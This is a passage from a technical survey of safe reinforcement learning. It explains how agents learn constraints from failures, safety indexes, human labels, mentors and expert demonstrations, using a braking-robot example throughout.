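Linear limits cannot describe every safe set of movements. Suppose a narrow pillar stands directly ahead of the agent. The agent can pass safely on the left with the movement (−0.05, 0.08) or on the right with (0.05, 0.08), but the movement halfway between them, (0, 0.08), would hit the pillar. Any set of linear limits that allows both safe movements also allows the one in the middle. The network therefore has to forbid a safe movement or allow the collision, however many examples it trains on or limits it uses.

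Returning the agent to an earlier state is easy in a simulator. With a real robot, someone would have to recreate, for example, a moment when it was 0.8 m from a wall and moving at 2 m/s. Pham and colleagues suggest replaying the recorded actions if the environment can be controlled that precisely. On a real robot, every failed attempt at recovery would be a real crash, so the number of failures the learning requires matters a great deal.

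A learned constraint can fail because of the choice of sensors, even when every failure label is right. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. An infrared camera supplied the labels, which counted wax above 72 °C as a failure. They trained one safety filter on ordinary camera images and another on both ordinary and infrared images. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the filter without it failed to 85% of the time. Wax at 71 °C and wax at 73 °C can look much the same. Mootz and colleagues point out that if a filter cannot tell two such states apart and must avoid the dangerous one, it will also refuse the safe one. Kim and colleagues found that infrared images helped even if the robot had them only during training, though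 it became more cautious.

### Fear, safety indexes and survival

Other algorithms use a simpler method to learn from failures which states are dangerous. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) label states only by how soon a catastrophe followed. After each catastrophe, their algorithm stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The designer chooses how many states count as dangerous, a number called the fear radius. A network called the fear model learns to predict danger from these examples. Training multiplies its prediction by a fixed fear factor and subtracts the result from the value of entering a state.

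The method also deals with forgetting. An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) learns the value of each action from a memory of recent experience. Once it avoids catastrophes, old examples of them drop out of its memory without being replaced, and its policy can drift back into the same mistakes. In a toy game where the player earns more reward higher up a hill but can fall off the top, the DQN kept falling occasionally throughout training. Agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

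The fear radius has the same weakness as the survival horizon. At full speed, the braking robot covers its last meter in five steps. With a radius of five, the fear model would react only inside that meter, where braking no longer helps. Lipton and colleagues had this problem in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed many times because their fear model reacted only in the last five moves. The researchers raised the radius to 20.

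A radius that is too large can also lower the agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, then adding an accurate fear model with fear factor λ lowers the average reward by at most λε. This bound is small for a robot that never needs to go near a wall, but larger for the robot barber that Lipton and colleagues imagine, which has to work close to the skin. The fear model also only penalizes danger, so an agent can accept the penalty in exchange for reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher than the DQN but lost lives at a similar rate.

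Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent that learns about danger only from violations has to keep violating the constraint to remember it. Their safe set actor-critic uses a safety index, a formula that rises before anything goes wrong:

φ = σ + dₘᵢₙⁿ − dⁿ − k ḋ.

Here d is the distance to an obstacle, dₘᵢₙ is the distance to keep, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the agent approaches. The designer chooses σ, n and k. The agent must bring φ down whenever it is above zero and otherwise keep it from rising above zero. From experience, it learns only how its actions change φ. In four navigation environments, the agent committed a few violations early in training, but the trained policies committed none. Three standard constrained methods with a threshold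 of zero never reached zero violations.

The safety index is also a hand-written constraint, so it can contain the same kind of error as other hand-written constraints. In the braking-robot example, with n = 1 and both σ and dₘᵢₙ close to zero, the result depends on k. If k is 1, φ reaches zero 2 m from the wall at full speed, which is early but safe. If k is 0.25, φ reaches zero at 0.5 m, which is too late to prevent a crash. Ma and colleagues follow a published design rule meant to guarantee that the agent always has a safe action. In this example, the rule would require k to be at least the top speed divided by the braking rate, so the designer would need knowledge that CERES does not need.

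Safe-CRL, introduced in *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, August 2026), does not use the horizon, the recovery policy or the resets. It trains simulated robots to reach goals, and the only safety information is that the episode ends when the robot fails. Earlier methods of this type learn which goals an action leads to but not how long the robot survives, so they can score reaching the goal and then falling over as highly as reaching it and staying upright. Safe-CRL estimates the chance that a future step, chosen at random with nearer steps more likely, comes before the failure. For a run that lasts L more steps, this "survival mass" is 1 − γᴸ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is about 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.99 for 500. Safe-CRL adds the logarithm of the estimate to each action's score, which greatly lowers the score of an action that soon leads to failure.

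The robots survived longer than the baseline in all 12 tasks. In one task, a humanoid that had to avoid pits spent 474 of 1,000 steps at the goal, up from 8. However, Safe-CRL forbids nothing, and failures remain common in the harder tasks. In another humanoid task, a version with smaller networks survived for 413 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 114 for the baseline. The researchers also had to decide what ends an episode. In their mazes, a fall counts as a failure but touching a wall does not. They acknowledge that the method does not directly address harms that do not end the episode.

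### A vase without a flag

CERES could correct the braking robot's half-meter rule after enough crashes. But if the robot knocks over a vase that does not trip the bump sensor and survives the next 20 steps, CERES labels the action that broke the vase as good. Any limit that would forbid this action then increases the constraint network's loss, so training pushes the network away from the constraint the designer would have wanted. Further driving adds more such examples. Lipton and colleagues' algorithm would store the same moment as safe, and Safe-CRL would count it as survival.

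*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to avoid failures, but the researchers define what counts as a failure. In their simulated task, a robot arm pushes an object past a fragile vase, and any collision with the vase is a failure. Before the system starts to practice the task, it learns from recorded examples to predict failures and from demonstrations how to get out of trouble. During a million steps of practice, about 1,900 episodes still included a collision. On a real robot arm, in three other tasks with 50 practice episodes each, the system reduced failures by 73% on average compared with the same training without it. The researchers defined the failures in these tasks too. In one, they assumed that the object was fragile and counted any contact with a wall as breakage.

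Flagging a harm takes less work than writing a constraint, because the designer has to name the harm but doesn't have to work out which speeds and distances lead to it. Lipton and colleagues say their method requires the ability to recognize catastrophes after they happen, which is often much easier than foreseeing them. But a designer who left the vase out of a written rule would probably leave it out of the flag too, for the same reason.

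A flag can also mark failures that the agent's last action didn't cause. Ma and colleagues tested their method on a simulated left turn across traffic, and a cost rate of about 0.5% remained because other cars occasionally drove into the agent's car after it had stopped. CERES always labels the last action before a failure as bad, so if it had used the same flag, it would have learned from these collisions that standing still is dangerous.

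People can provide some of the information that would otherwise come from the flag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses an annotator's labels on the robot's observations, so the failure set can include harms that no simple sensor detects. For example, an annotator may well mark a broken vase that a bump sensor would not detect. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) show an agent short image sequences of situations that lead to danger, and the agent then avoids similar situations. The agent does not have to fail first, but someone has to choose the sequences.

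## Theory: how much failure the learning requires

A robot that learns its stopping distance from a failure flag learns nothing from the flag until it crashes. Researchers have proved how many failures this kind of learning can require, and what an agent would need to know in advance to learn without failing.

### Why an agent cannot judge an untried action

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent must choose between two actions, A and B. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Suppose it picks A with probability p. It then fails with probability p if A leads to Hell, and with probability 1 − p if B does. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so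 no method of choosing guarantees better than even odds of reaching Heaven. A larger network or more computing power would not help, because the agent would still lack the information it needs.

A mistake does little harm if the agent can go back and choose again. Most theory of reinforcement learning assumes that it can, for example because the environment resets regularly or because every state can be reached from every other. Another common approach compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position, so an agent permanently trapped where every action is equally bad counts as performing perfectly.

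In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to meet this standard eventually in any computable environment. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because something it has not tried recently might turn out to be better. They prove that, with probability one, any given event therefore either happens at some point or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. This means the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, and losing that ability would severely handicap a capable agent in the real world. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. It does not apply to an agent that stops exploring and settles for a policy that may not be the best, or to one that can get information without trying everything itself.

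### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

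A good policy can fail this test. One that fails once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000. After one failure, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to establish the same bound. The bound also applies only to a fixed policy. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so earlier trials without a failure are not strictly evidence about how it behaves now.

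Finding out which actions are dangerous takes a similar number of trials. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions, where unsafe action a causes damage with probability μₐ. If the agent discards an action the first time it causes damage, it tries each unsafe action 1/μₐ times on average. Ten actions that each cause damage in 1% of tries would therefore take an average of 1,000 tries to expose, but would cause only ten failures. Rare dangers mostly make learning slower, but the small number of failures offers little reassurance if one of them is irreversible.

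Tolerating some damage leads to more failures per unsafe action than tolerating none. If the designer accepts a damage rate of up to 1%, one failure is weak evidence that an action is unsafe, so the agent must run a statistical test on each action. Suppose the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly discarding an action with a 0.5% damage rate. On average, detecting an action just over the 1% limit then takes more than 1,500 tries and causes more than 15 failures.

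### *Assured RL*

The action that causes damage can come several steps before it, as with the braking robot, so discarding only the last action before the damage is not enough. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives a model-free algorithm that handles this delay.

At each step the agent receives a damage signal d as well as a reward. The signal is 1 if the step broke a constraint and 0 otherwise, so it does the same job as CERES's failure flag. The agent uses it to learn a barrier function B(s, a), which starts at 0 for every state and action and can only be 0 or −∞. After a step from state s to state s′, the agent updates it:

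B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + maxₐ′ B(s′, a′).

The logarithm is 0 without damage and −∞ with it. The last term is −∞ only if the agent has already ruled out every action in the new state. The agent therefore rules out an action permanently if damage follows at once or if the action leads to a state with no permitted actions left. It learns the ordinary estimate of future reward, Q(s, a), alongside the barrier:

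Q(s, a) ← B(s, a) + (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)),

where η is the learning rate. An action with B = −∞ also has Q = −∞, however much reward it brings, and the agent stops choosing it.

Suppose the braking robot rounds its distance and speed to a grid. When it is just in front of the wall at full speed, every action leads to a crash, so after crashing once with each action it has no permitted action left in that state. From then on, the algorithm ends the episode whenever the robot reaches that state and counts this as damage. This lets the robot rule out earlier actions without crashing again, until it has ruled out everything that leads into the backward reachable tube. Each crash eliminates one state-action pair, so the robot cannot crash more times than there are pairs that can directly cause a crash.

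Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy's barrier value is 0 exactly when its probability of ever causing damage is 0. So once the agent has learned the best possible barrier function, it can pursue reward using any of the permitted actions and stay safe with probability one. This guarantee is much stronger than the CMDP's limit on average cost.

The guarantee applies after learning, and it may take a long time to arrive. The 2021 paper bounds the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair by

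(L + 1) × (N/ρ) × ln(N + 1).

Here N is the number of state–action pairs, L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. A robot with 50 distances, 20 speeds and 5 actions has 5,000 pairs. With a delay of ten steps and no randomness, the bound is about 470,000 samples. If some transitions have a probability of 1 in 100, the bound is 47 million. Castellano and colleagues concede that the bound is loose. It also assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state on request, which in practice requires a simulator.

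The number of states has to be finite, and the agent learns about each one separately, so it learns nothing about 1.9 m/s from a crash at 2 m/s. Adding eight distance sensors with ten possible readings each would turn the 5,000 pairs into 500 billion. CERES's neural network can generalize across states, but it has no such guarantee. Under the probability-one standard, the agent will also eventually rule out every action if each has some tiny chance of damage, perhaps because another vehicle may hit the robot while it stands still.

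In a small maze where touching a wall counted as damage, 1,000 agents trained with the algorithm learned about as fast as ordinary Q-learning agents. Their collisions levelled off, while the ordinary agents kept hitting walls. The comparison slightly favours the algorithm, because the ordinary agents chose some actions at random, including ones they had already learned were bad. Neither the experiment nor the proofs test whether the damage signal is accurate. In the 2021 paper, Castellano and colleagues state that a model-free agent cannot avoid unsafe events during training.

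### Labels instead of crashes

A person can often see that an action is dangerous without watching it happen. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses this to remove failures from training altogether. Between episodes, its algorithm, SABRE, can query a labeler on whether an action a would be safe in a state s that the agent has already visited. The true label, f*(s, a), is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe.

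SABRE starts with a set F of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict the labels. The agent may use only policies that are safe according to every remaining candidate. Within that limit, SABRE directs it to states where the candidates disagree and collects labels there. Each label removes candidates, which makes more policies available. When exploration ends, the agent maximizes reward among the policies known to be safe.

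The theorem has three parts. The agent never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy π̂ earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy:

V(π̂) ≥ max V(π) over safe policies π − ε.

Ignoring logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the numbers of episodes and labels are at most of order

episodes: H⁴ ε⁻¹ log(1/δ) d_Π d_θ² d_VC + H d_Π n_Alg,

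labels: A H² log(1/ε) log(1/δ) d_Π d_θ² d_VC.

H is the number of steps in an episode, A is the number of actions, and n_Alg is the number of episodes the underlying learning algorithm needs to reach accuracy ε/H². d_VC measures the complexity of the candidate rules, d_Π measures the complexity of the environment, and d_θ measures how quickly labels settle disagreements. The label bound depends only logarithmically on ε, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it, while the episode bound grows at least tenfold. In a small test with 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered.

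The theorem assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. A person must supply both the candidates and the starting policy. Suppose every candidate rule concerns only the distance to the wall and the robot's speed. Three meters from the wall, every candidate classifies driving on as safe, so SABRE never queries the labeler, who would have objected, and the robot drives over the vase. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on having the true rule among the candidates a major limitation.

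The labeler also needs to know the consequences of the agent's actions. The safe policy must have a safe action available wherever the agent ends up, so the labels must forbid entering the last meter before the wall at full speed, as well as the collision itself. A labeler who thinks the agent can stop in half a meter will put the original consequence error into the labels.

### Starting from a safe policy

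Two algorithms from 2026 rely more heavily on the starting policy. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every policy their agent runs during training stays within the cost limits, with high probability. The agent has to start with a policy strictly inside the limits, which leaves it some room to explore. The gap between its final policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so halving the gap takes four times as many episodes. If the agent is given a safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid violations. If it is given neither, it has to violate the limits for a while, although the total violation stays below a constant however long it trains. Like other CMDP limits, these apply only to expected cost.

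*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents the other algorithm, SOOPER. It learns a model of the environment and switches to the safe policy when exploration becomes too risky. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the safe policy takes over after that action. The agent may explore only while the sum is below the limit d. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, it can take an exploratory action if the estimate is 3 but not if it is 5. If the assumptions hold, then with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode.

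However, somebody has to supply a policy that is actually safe. Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits, which is a set of hand-written constraints. If a designer supplied the half-meter rule as the safe policy, the assumption of safety would be false and the robot could crash in the first episode. SOOPER can instead get its starting policy from recorded data or a simulator, but the designer still supplies the cost function and the limit, which may contain harm-definition errors.

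### Cautious models and simulators

An agent can also predict a failure from a model of how its surroundings respond. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that this requires prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the environment. The paper's agent starts with a rough model and a bound on how wrong that model can be. It draws many sample models that are consistent with its data and accepts only policies that stay within the cost limit, with some margin, in all of them. As data accumulates, the samples become more alike and the agent can be less cautious.

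The proof holds only if at least one sample is close to the truth. If each sample has a probability q of being close, it takes about 3/q samples to be 95% confident of getting one, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials. For a system with four state variables, the formula requires at least 9,000 samples when B = 2 and more than 200 trillion when B = 4. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

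Humans specify the rough model and B. Suppose a designer is confident that the robot can brake at 1.8 to 2.2 m/s². The most cautious stopping distance at 2 m/s is then 1.11 m. On a wet floor where the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 m. If it starts to brake 1.11 m from a wall, it hits the wall at 1.3 m/s. This is a consequence error in the model, because the designer's range excluded the actual braking rate.

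In a simulator, an agent can crash thousands of times without doing real damage, or complete 3,000 clean trials overnight. However, the 3/n bound applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. Its designers decide what it contains and what counts as damage, and they can leave out a hazard, as with the lion missing from the agent's training simulator in the cartoon by Anwar and colleagues.

### Asking a mentor

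Plaut and colleagues escape from Heaven or Hell by letting the agent ask. When the agent is in an unfamiliar state, a mentor shows it what to do. (A supervisor who blocks dangerous actions would have to watch every step.) The agent must be able to apply the advice to similar states. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and π is the mentor's policy, they assume that

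|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

In other words, following advice that the mentor gave in a nearby state is almost as safe as asking again. The agent asks when it has no relevant advice from a close enough state. It also occasionally asks at random, to improve its predictions of what the mentor would do.

The result guarantees that, as a single run without resets gets longer, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an earlier guarantee for catastrophe alone, in which the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero as well as the average per step. The total matters because an agent with a 50% chance of catastrophe over a million steps has an average chance of only 1 in 2 million per step.

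The drawback is the number of questions, which over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2m + 1)/(2m + 2)) when m numbers describe the state. Ignoring constant factors, a robot with two such numbers, distance and speed, would ask about 100,000 questions in a million steps. With ten numbers, it would ask on more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not yet practical and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the burden. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, asks more often when it expects to learn more from exploring. It eventually performs at least as well as its mentor while asking less and less, but Cohen and colleagues do not give a comparable limit on the number of questions.

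Here the agent still depends on human judgment, through the mentor's behavior and the measure of distance. The agent is guaranteed to be nearly as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor breaks vases, the agent may break them too. A careful mentor helps only if the agent knows when to ask. If the agent's description of the state leaves out vases, a room with a vase is at distance zero from the same room without one, and the agent drives on without asking.

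### Does it help to be model-free?

The model-free robot has one clear advantage on the wet floor, which is that it doesn't rely on a braking rate that could be wrong. With enough experience, it will learn to stop 2 m from the wall. But it will learn this by crashing, while a robot with even a roughly correct model could have braked in time on its first approach.

A learned model can also reduce the number of failures when the agent has no prior knowledge. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained agents in Safety Gym that learned both the environment's behavior and the constraint from experience. On one navigation task, their agent needed about 10,000 steps, while a model-free Lagrangian method needed 4 million. They describe this as 40 times more efficient, but the ratio of their figures is 400. In the first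 10,000 training steps, their agent had between 7 and 231 violations, depending on the task. They report that the model-free methods had several orders of magnitude more. Some of the advantage may come from cleaner inputs, since their agent received the relative positions of objects instead of simulated lidar readings.

Still, the number of violations was never zero, and Liu and colleagues consider early violations inevitable for an agent with no prior knowledge. SABRE had none in its test, even though its learning algorithm was model-free, because it had a safe policy, the right set of candidate rules and a labeler. Prior knowledge therefore seems to matter more than a model for avoiding the first failure. A model is one way to supply that knowledge, and it also lets the agent learn more from each failure.

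Model-free learning is reasonable when failures do little harm, as in Liu and colleagues' example of a robot that damages some tomatoes while learning to pick them. When failures are irreversible, lacking a model is a disadvantage unless a person warns the agent of the failures a model would have let it predict.

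## Theory: what safe demonstrations reveal about a constraint

Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from demonstrations by an expert who respects it. If the expert passes up behavior that would have earned more reward, the learner infers that the behavior was forbidden. In the cartoon by Anwar and colleagues, the lower bridge is the quicker route, so an expert who keeps taking the upper one is evidence of the lion on the lower route.

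### From lost reward to a prohibition

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this inference into a calculation. The learner starts with the reward function, a model of the environment without the constraint, and some demonstrations. It assumes that the expert chooses among routes with some randomness but prefers those with a high total reward. Under a constraint C, the probability of a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

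P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 otherwise.

Here β measures how reliably the expert picks the best route, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over every route that C allows. The learner chooses the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. The rewards are fixed, so it can only raise that probability by forbidding routes to make Z(C) smaller, and forbidding high-reward routes reduces Z(C) most. It can't forbid a route the expert took, because the demonstrations would then have a probability of zero.

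Suppose that the lower bridge earns 10, the upper bridge 9 and a path through a swamp 2, with β = 1. An expert with no constraint would take the upper bridge on about 27% of trips, so the probability of ten such trips in a row would be about 2 in a million. If the learner assumes that the lower bridge is forbidden, the probability of taking the upper bridge on each trip rises to 99.9%. If it assumes that only the swamp is forbidden, the probability stays at about 27%. The demonstrations therefore provide strong evidence about the lower bridge and almost none about the swamp, however dangerous the swamp is.

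The most probable constraint forbids everything the expert did not do, including entering the swamp. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one prohibition at a time. They choose the one that rules out the remaining routes with the greatest total probability, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a chosen amount. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, their algorithm failed to find a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agent was heading for the bottom right corner and would rarely have made that move anyway.

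In one experiment, researchers recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred that something blocked the middle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three clear ones. It requires that no demonstration violates the constraint, so if one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, it could not have marked the squares that person touched.

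### A game between a policy and a cost function

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give a method that also works for robots with continuous positions and speeds. They treat the problem as a game in which one algorithm chooses a policy and another chooses a cost function. Write J(π, c) for the total cost that policy π is expected to incur under cost function c. The game has four steps:

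1. Start with any cost function from a class that the designer has chosen.
2. Train a policy to maximize reward while its total cost stays no higher than the expert's.
3. Choose the cost function c that makes J(π, c) − J(expert, c) as large as possible, averaged over the policies trained so far. (A further term keeps c from jumping around between rounds.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the cost function that works best on held-out data.

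In the bridge example, the first policy crosses the lower bridge and the expert doesn't, so the new cost function penalizes crossing it. The next policy takes the upper bridge, which leaves no difference between the policy and the expert to penalize.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the designer's class of cost functions contains the true one, then one of the learned cost functions leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's true cost can exceed the expert's, but only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. This guarantee holds even if the expert is not optimal. However, it covers the policy only on the demonstrated task and doesn't require the learned constraint to be correct anywhere else.

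The learned constraint may forbid far too much. Training usually encourages some randomness, so the policy occasionally visits every state it can reach, and the cost function that best separates the policy from the expert penalizes every state the expert did not visit. This does no harm while the task stays the same, but an agent with a new goal may need some of those states. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. In a simulated maze with ten tasks, a constraint learned from one task contained false walls that blocked more than half of the tasks, while one learned from all ten came close to the real walls.

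Recovering the true cost function exactly takes much more data. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many different expert policies as there are state–action pairs, each optimal for its task and giving up reward to stay within the limit. For the braking robot with its 5,000 pairs, that means 5,000 experts with different goals. Kim and colleagues consider this condition too strong and settle for a weaker guarantee. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, and enough tasks have been demonstrated, the learned policies will on average be nearly as safe as the experts.

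### The tube instead of the failure set

Qadri and colleagues prove that a perfect learner of this kind would find the whole backward reachable tube rather than just the failure set. The tube contains every state from which the robot can no longer avoid the wall.

Their argument starts with a lemma about two problems. In both, the expert maximizes reward, but in the first it must never enter the failure set, and in the second it must never enter the tube. Any policy that enters the tube will end up in the failure set, so a policy that avoids failure must also avoid the tube. The converse holds because the tube contains the failure set. The two problems therefore allow the same policies and have the same best ones. An expert who thinks only about the wall behaves the same as one who thinks about stopping distances, so it is impossible to distinguish them from demonstrations, however many there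 are.

(The lemma needs some care if wind or friction can disturb the robot. Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst possible disturbance, while their proof treats failure inside it as certain. With milder disturbances, an expert could pass through part of the tube and survive.)

The theorem follows one round of the game. The learner begins with no constraint, and its policy is random enough to visit every state sometimes. A classifier then learns to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. Its ideal output for a state s is

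ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. Inside the tube ρ_expert is zero, so ĉ is infinite. Everywhere else both frequencies are positive and ĉ is finite. The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the tube.

The proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, but real experts don't usually drive at a wall at full speed and brake at the last possible moment. If nobody in the demonstrations comes closer than 1.5 m at 2 m/s, ĉ is infinite from 1.5 m inwards, and the learner has found the demonstrators' safety margin rather than the tube. Qadri and colleagues concede that complete coverage is hard to guarantee, and they suggest combining many tasks, as Kim and colleagues do. At best, safe demonstrations reveal the tube, and with thinner coverage the learned constraint will tend to be larger.

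They tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The agile car could change its speed and turn more than twice as sharply as the other. For each car, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals and ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on them. They also computed each car's tube directly from its equations of motion. The learned constraints resembled the computed tubes, with some errors where demonstrations were sparse. The tube was clearly larger than the obstacle for the less agile car but almost the same as the obstacle for the agile one. This may explain why earlier researchers, who mostly tested agile systems, thought they were recovering the failure set. The test was small and used a single obstacle, but its results agree with the proof.

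The result is encouraging for consequence errors such as the half-meter rule. Demonstrations by a skilled driver of the same robot already reflect the stopping distance, so nobody has to calculate it.

### Different brakes

The learned constraint also depends on the demonstrator's brakes. At 2 m/s, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² has a tube that begins 1 m from the wall. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² has a stopping distance of 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m, so its tube begins 0.5 m from the wall. If a designer transfers a constraint learned from one robot to the other, the stopping distance will be wrong.

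The damage depends on how the new robot uses the constraint. A policy that plans ahead avoids every action that would lead it into the forbidden region later. A filter that acts only at the boundary lets the robot drive freely until it gets there, then brakes as hard as it can.

| Demonstrator's brakes | New robot's brakes | Learned boundary at 2 m/s | Policy that plans ahead | Filter at the boundary |
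|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 1 m | safe, slows down earlier than necessary | safe, stops half a meter early |
| 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 0.5 m | safe, starts to brake at 1 m | hits the wall at 1.4 m/s |

Transferring the constraint from a demonstrator with weaker brakes only makes the new robot more cautious than it needs to be. If the demonstrator has the stronger brakes, the new robot receives the half-meter rule, and with a filter it crashes just as it would under the hand-written version.

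A planner can repair this error because the forbidden region also covers lower speeds. Suppose the robot with weak brakes is moving at 2 m/s and brakes fully 0.9 m from the wall. Ten centimeters from the wall it is still moving at 0.9 m/s, which is too fast even for the strong brakes, so it enters the forbidden region. The planner predicts this and starts braking 1 m from the wall instead. A model-free agent can't predict it, so it has to enter the forbidden region to learn that 0.9 m was too late, and it then hits the wall. Safe transfer in this direction therefore needs a simulator or a model with the correct brakes.

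Qadri and colleagues analyze policies that respect the constraint over the whole run, and they agree that a constraint from a very agile system does not further restrict a less agile one. They also state that a constraint from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious, but this appears to be a mistake. By their own account, the less agile system has the larger tube. A policy that stays out of the larger tube also stays out of the smaller one inside it, so the transferred constraint adds no restriction.

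Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations from systems that move differently and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. At a speed of 2 m/s, brakes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 m/s² would give boundaries of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 m, so only the last 0.125 m would remain forbidden. This method would also remove false prohibitions that appear in only some of the constraints, but it would drop a dangerous state if just one learner had wrongly classified it as safe. Qadri and colleagues have not yet tested the idea, and a robot using the result would still have to work out its own stopping distance.

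### What the expert's behavior leaves open

Most of these methods need the correct reward function. Many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations, so researchers usually give the learner the reward and have it infer only the constraint (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). If that reward leaves out something the expert enjoys, such as the view from the upper bridge, the learner wrongly infers that the options the expert passed up are forbidden.

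Inferring the reward from the same demonstrations is also difficult. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. In one example, an expert repeatedly chooses, with some randomness, between actions worth 0 and 2. Without a constraint, the expert would choose the better action 88% of the time. A constraint limits this to 75%, so the expert chooses that action exactly 75% of the time.

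A learner that ignored the rule would conclude that the better action is worth 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) more than the other, but one that knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because a difference of 2 or 200 would produce the same behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that active limits generally hide information about the reward in this way. They also prove that a learned reward is reliable under slightly different dynamics and arbitrary thresholds only if the learner has recovered it exactly, apart from a constant. Demonstrations in one environment are not enough for exact recovery unless the designer narrows down the possible rewards in advance.

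Scobee and Sastry avoided this problem in their test by first learning the reward from volunteers who crossed the same floor when it was empty, and then inferring the obstacle. This works if someone can record the expert without the constraint, which is easy when the constraint is an obstacle on the floor and much harder when it is a lion.

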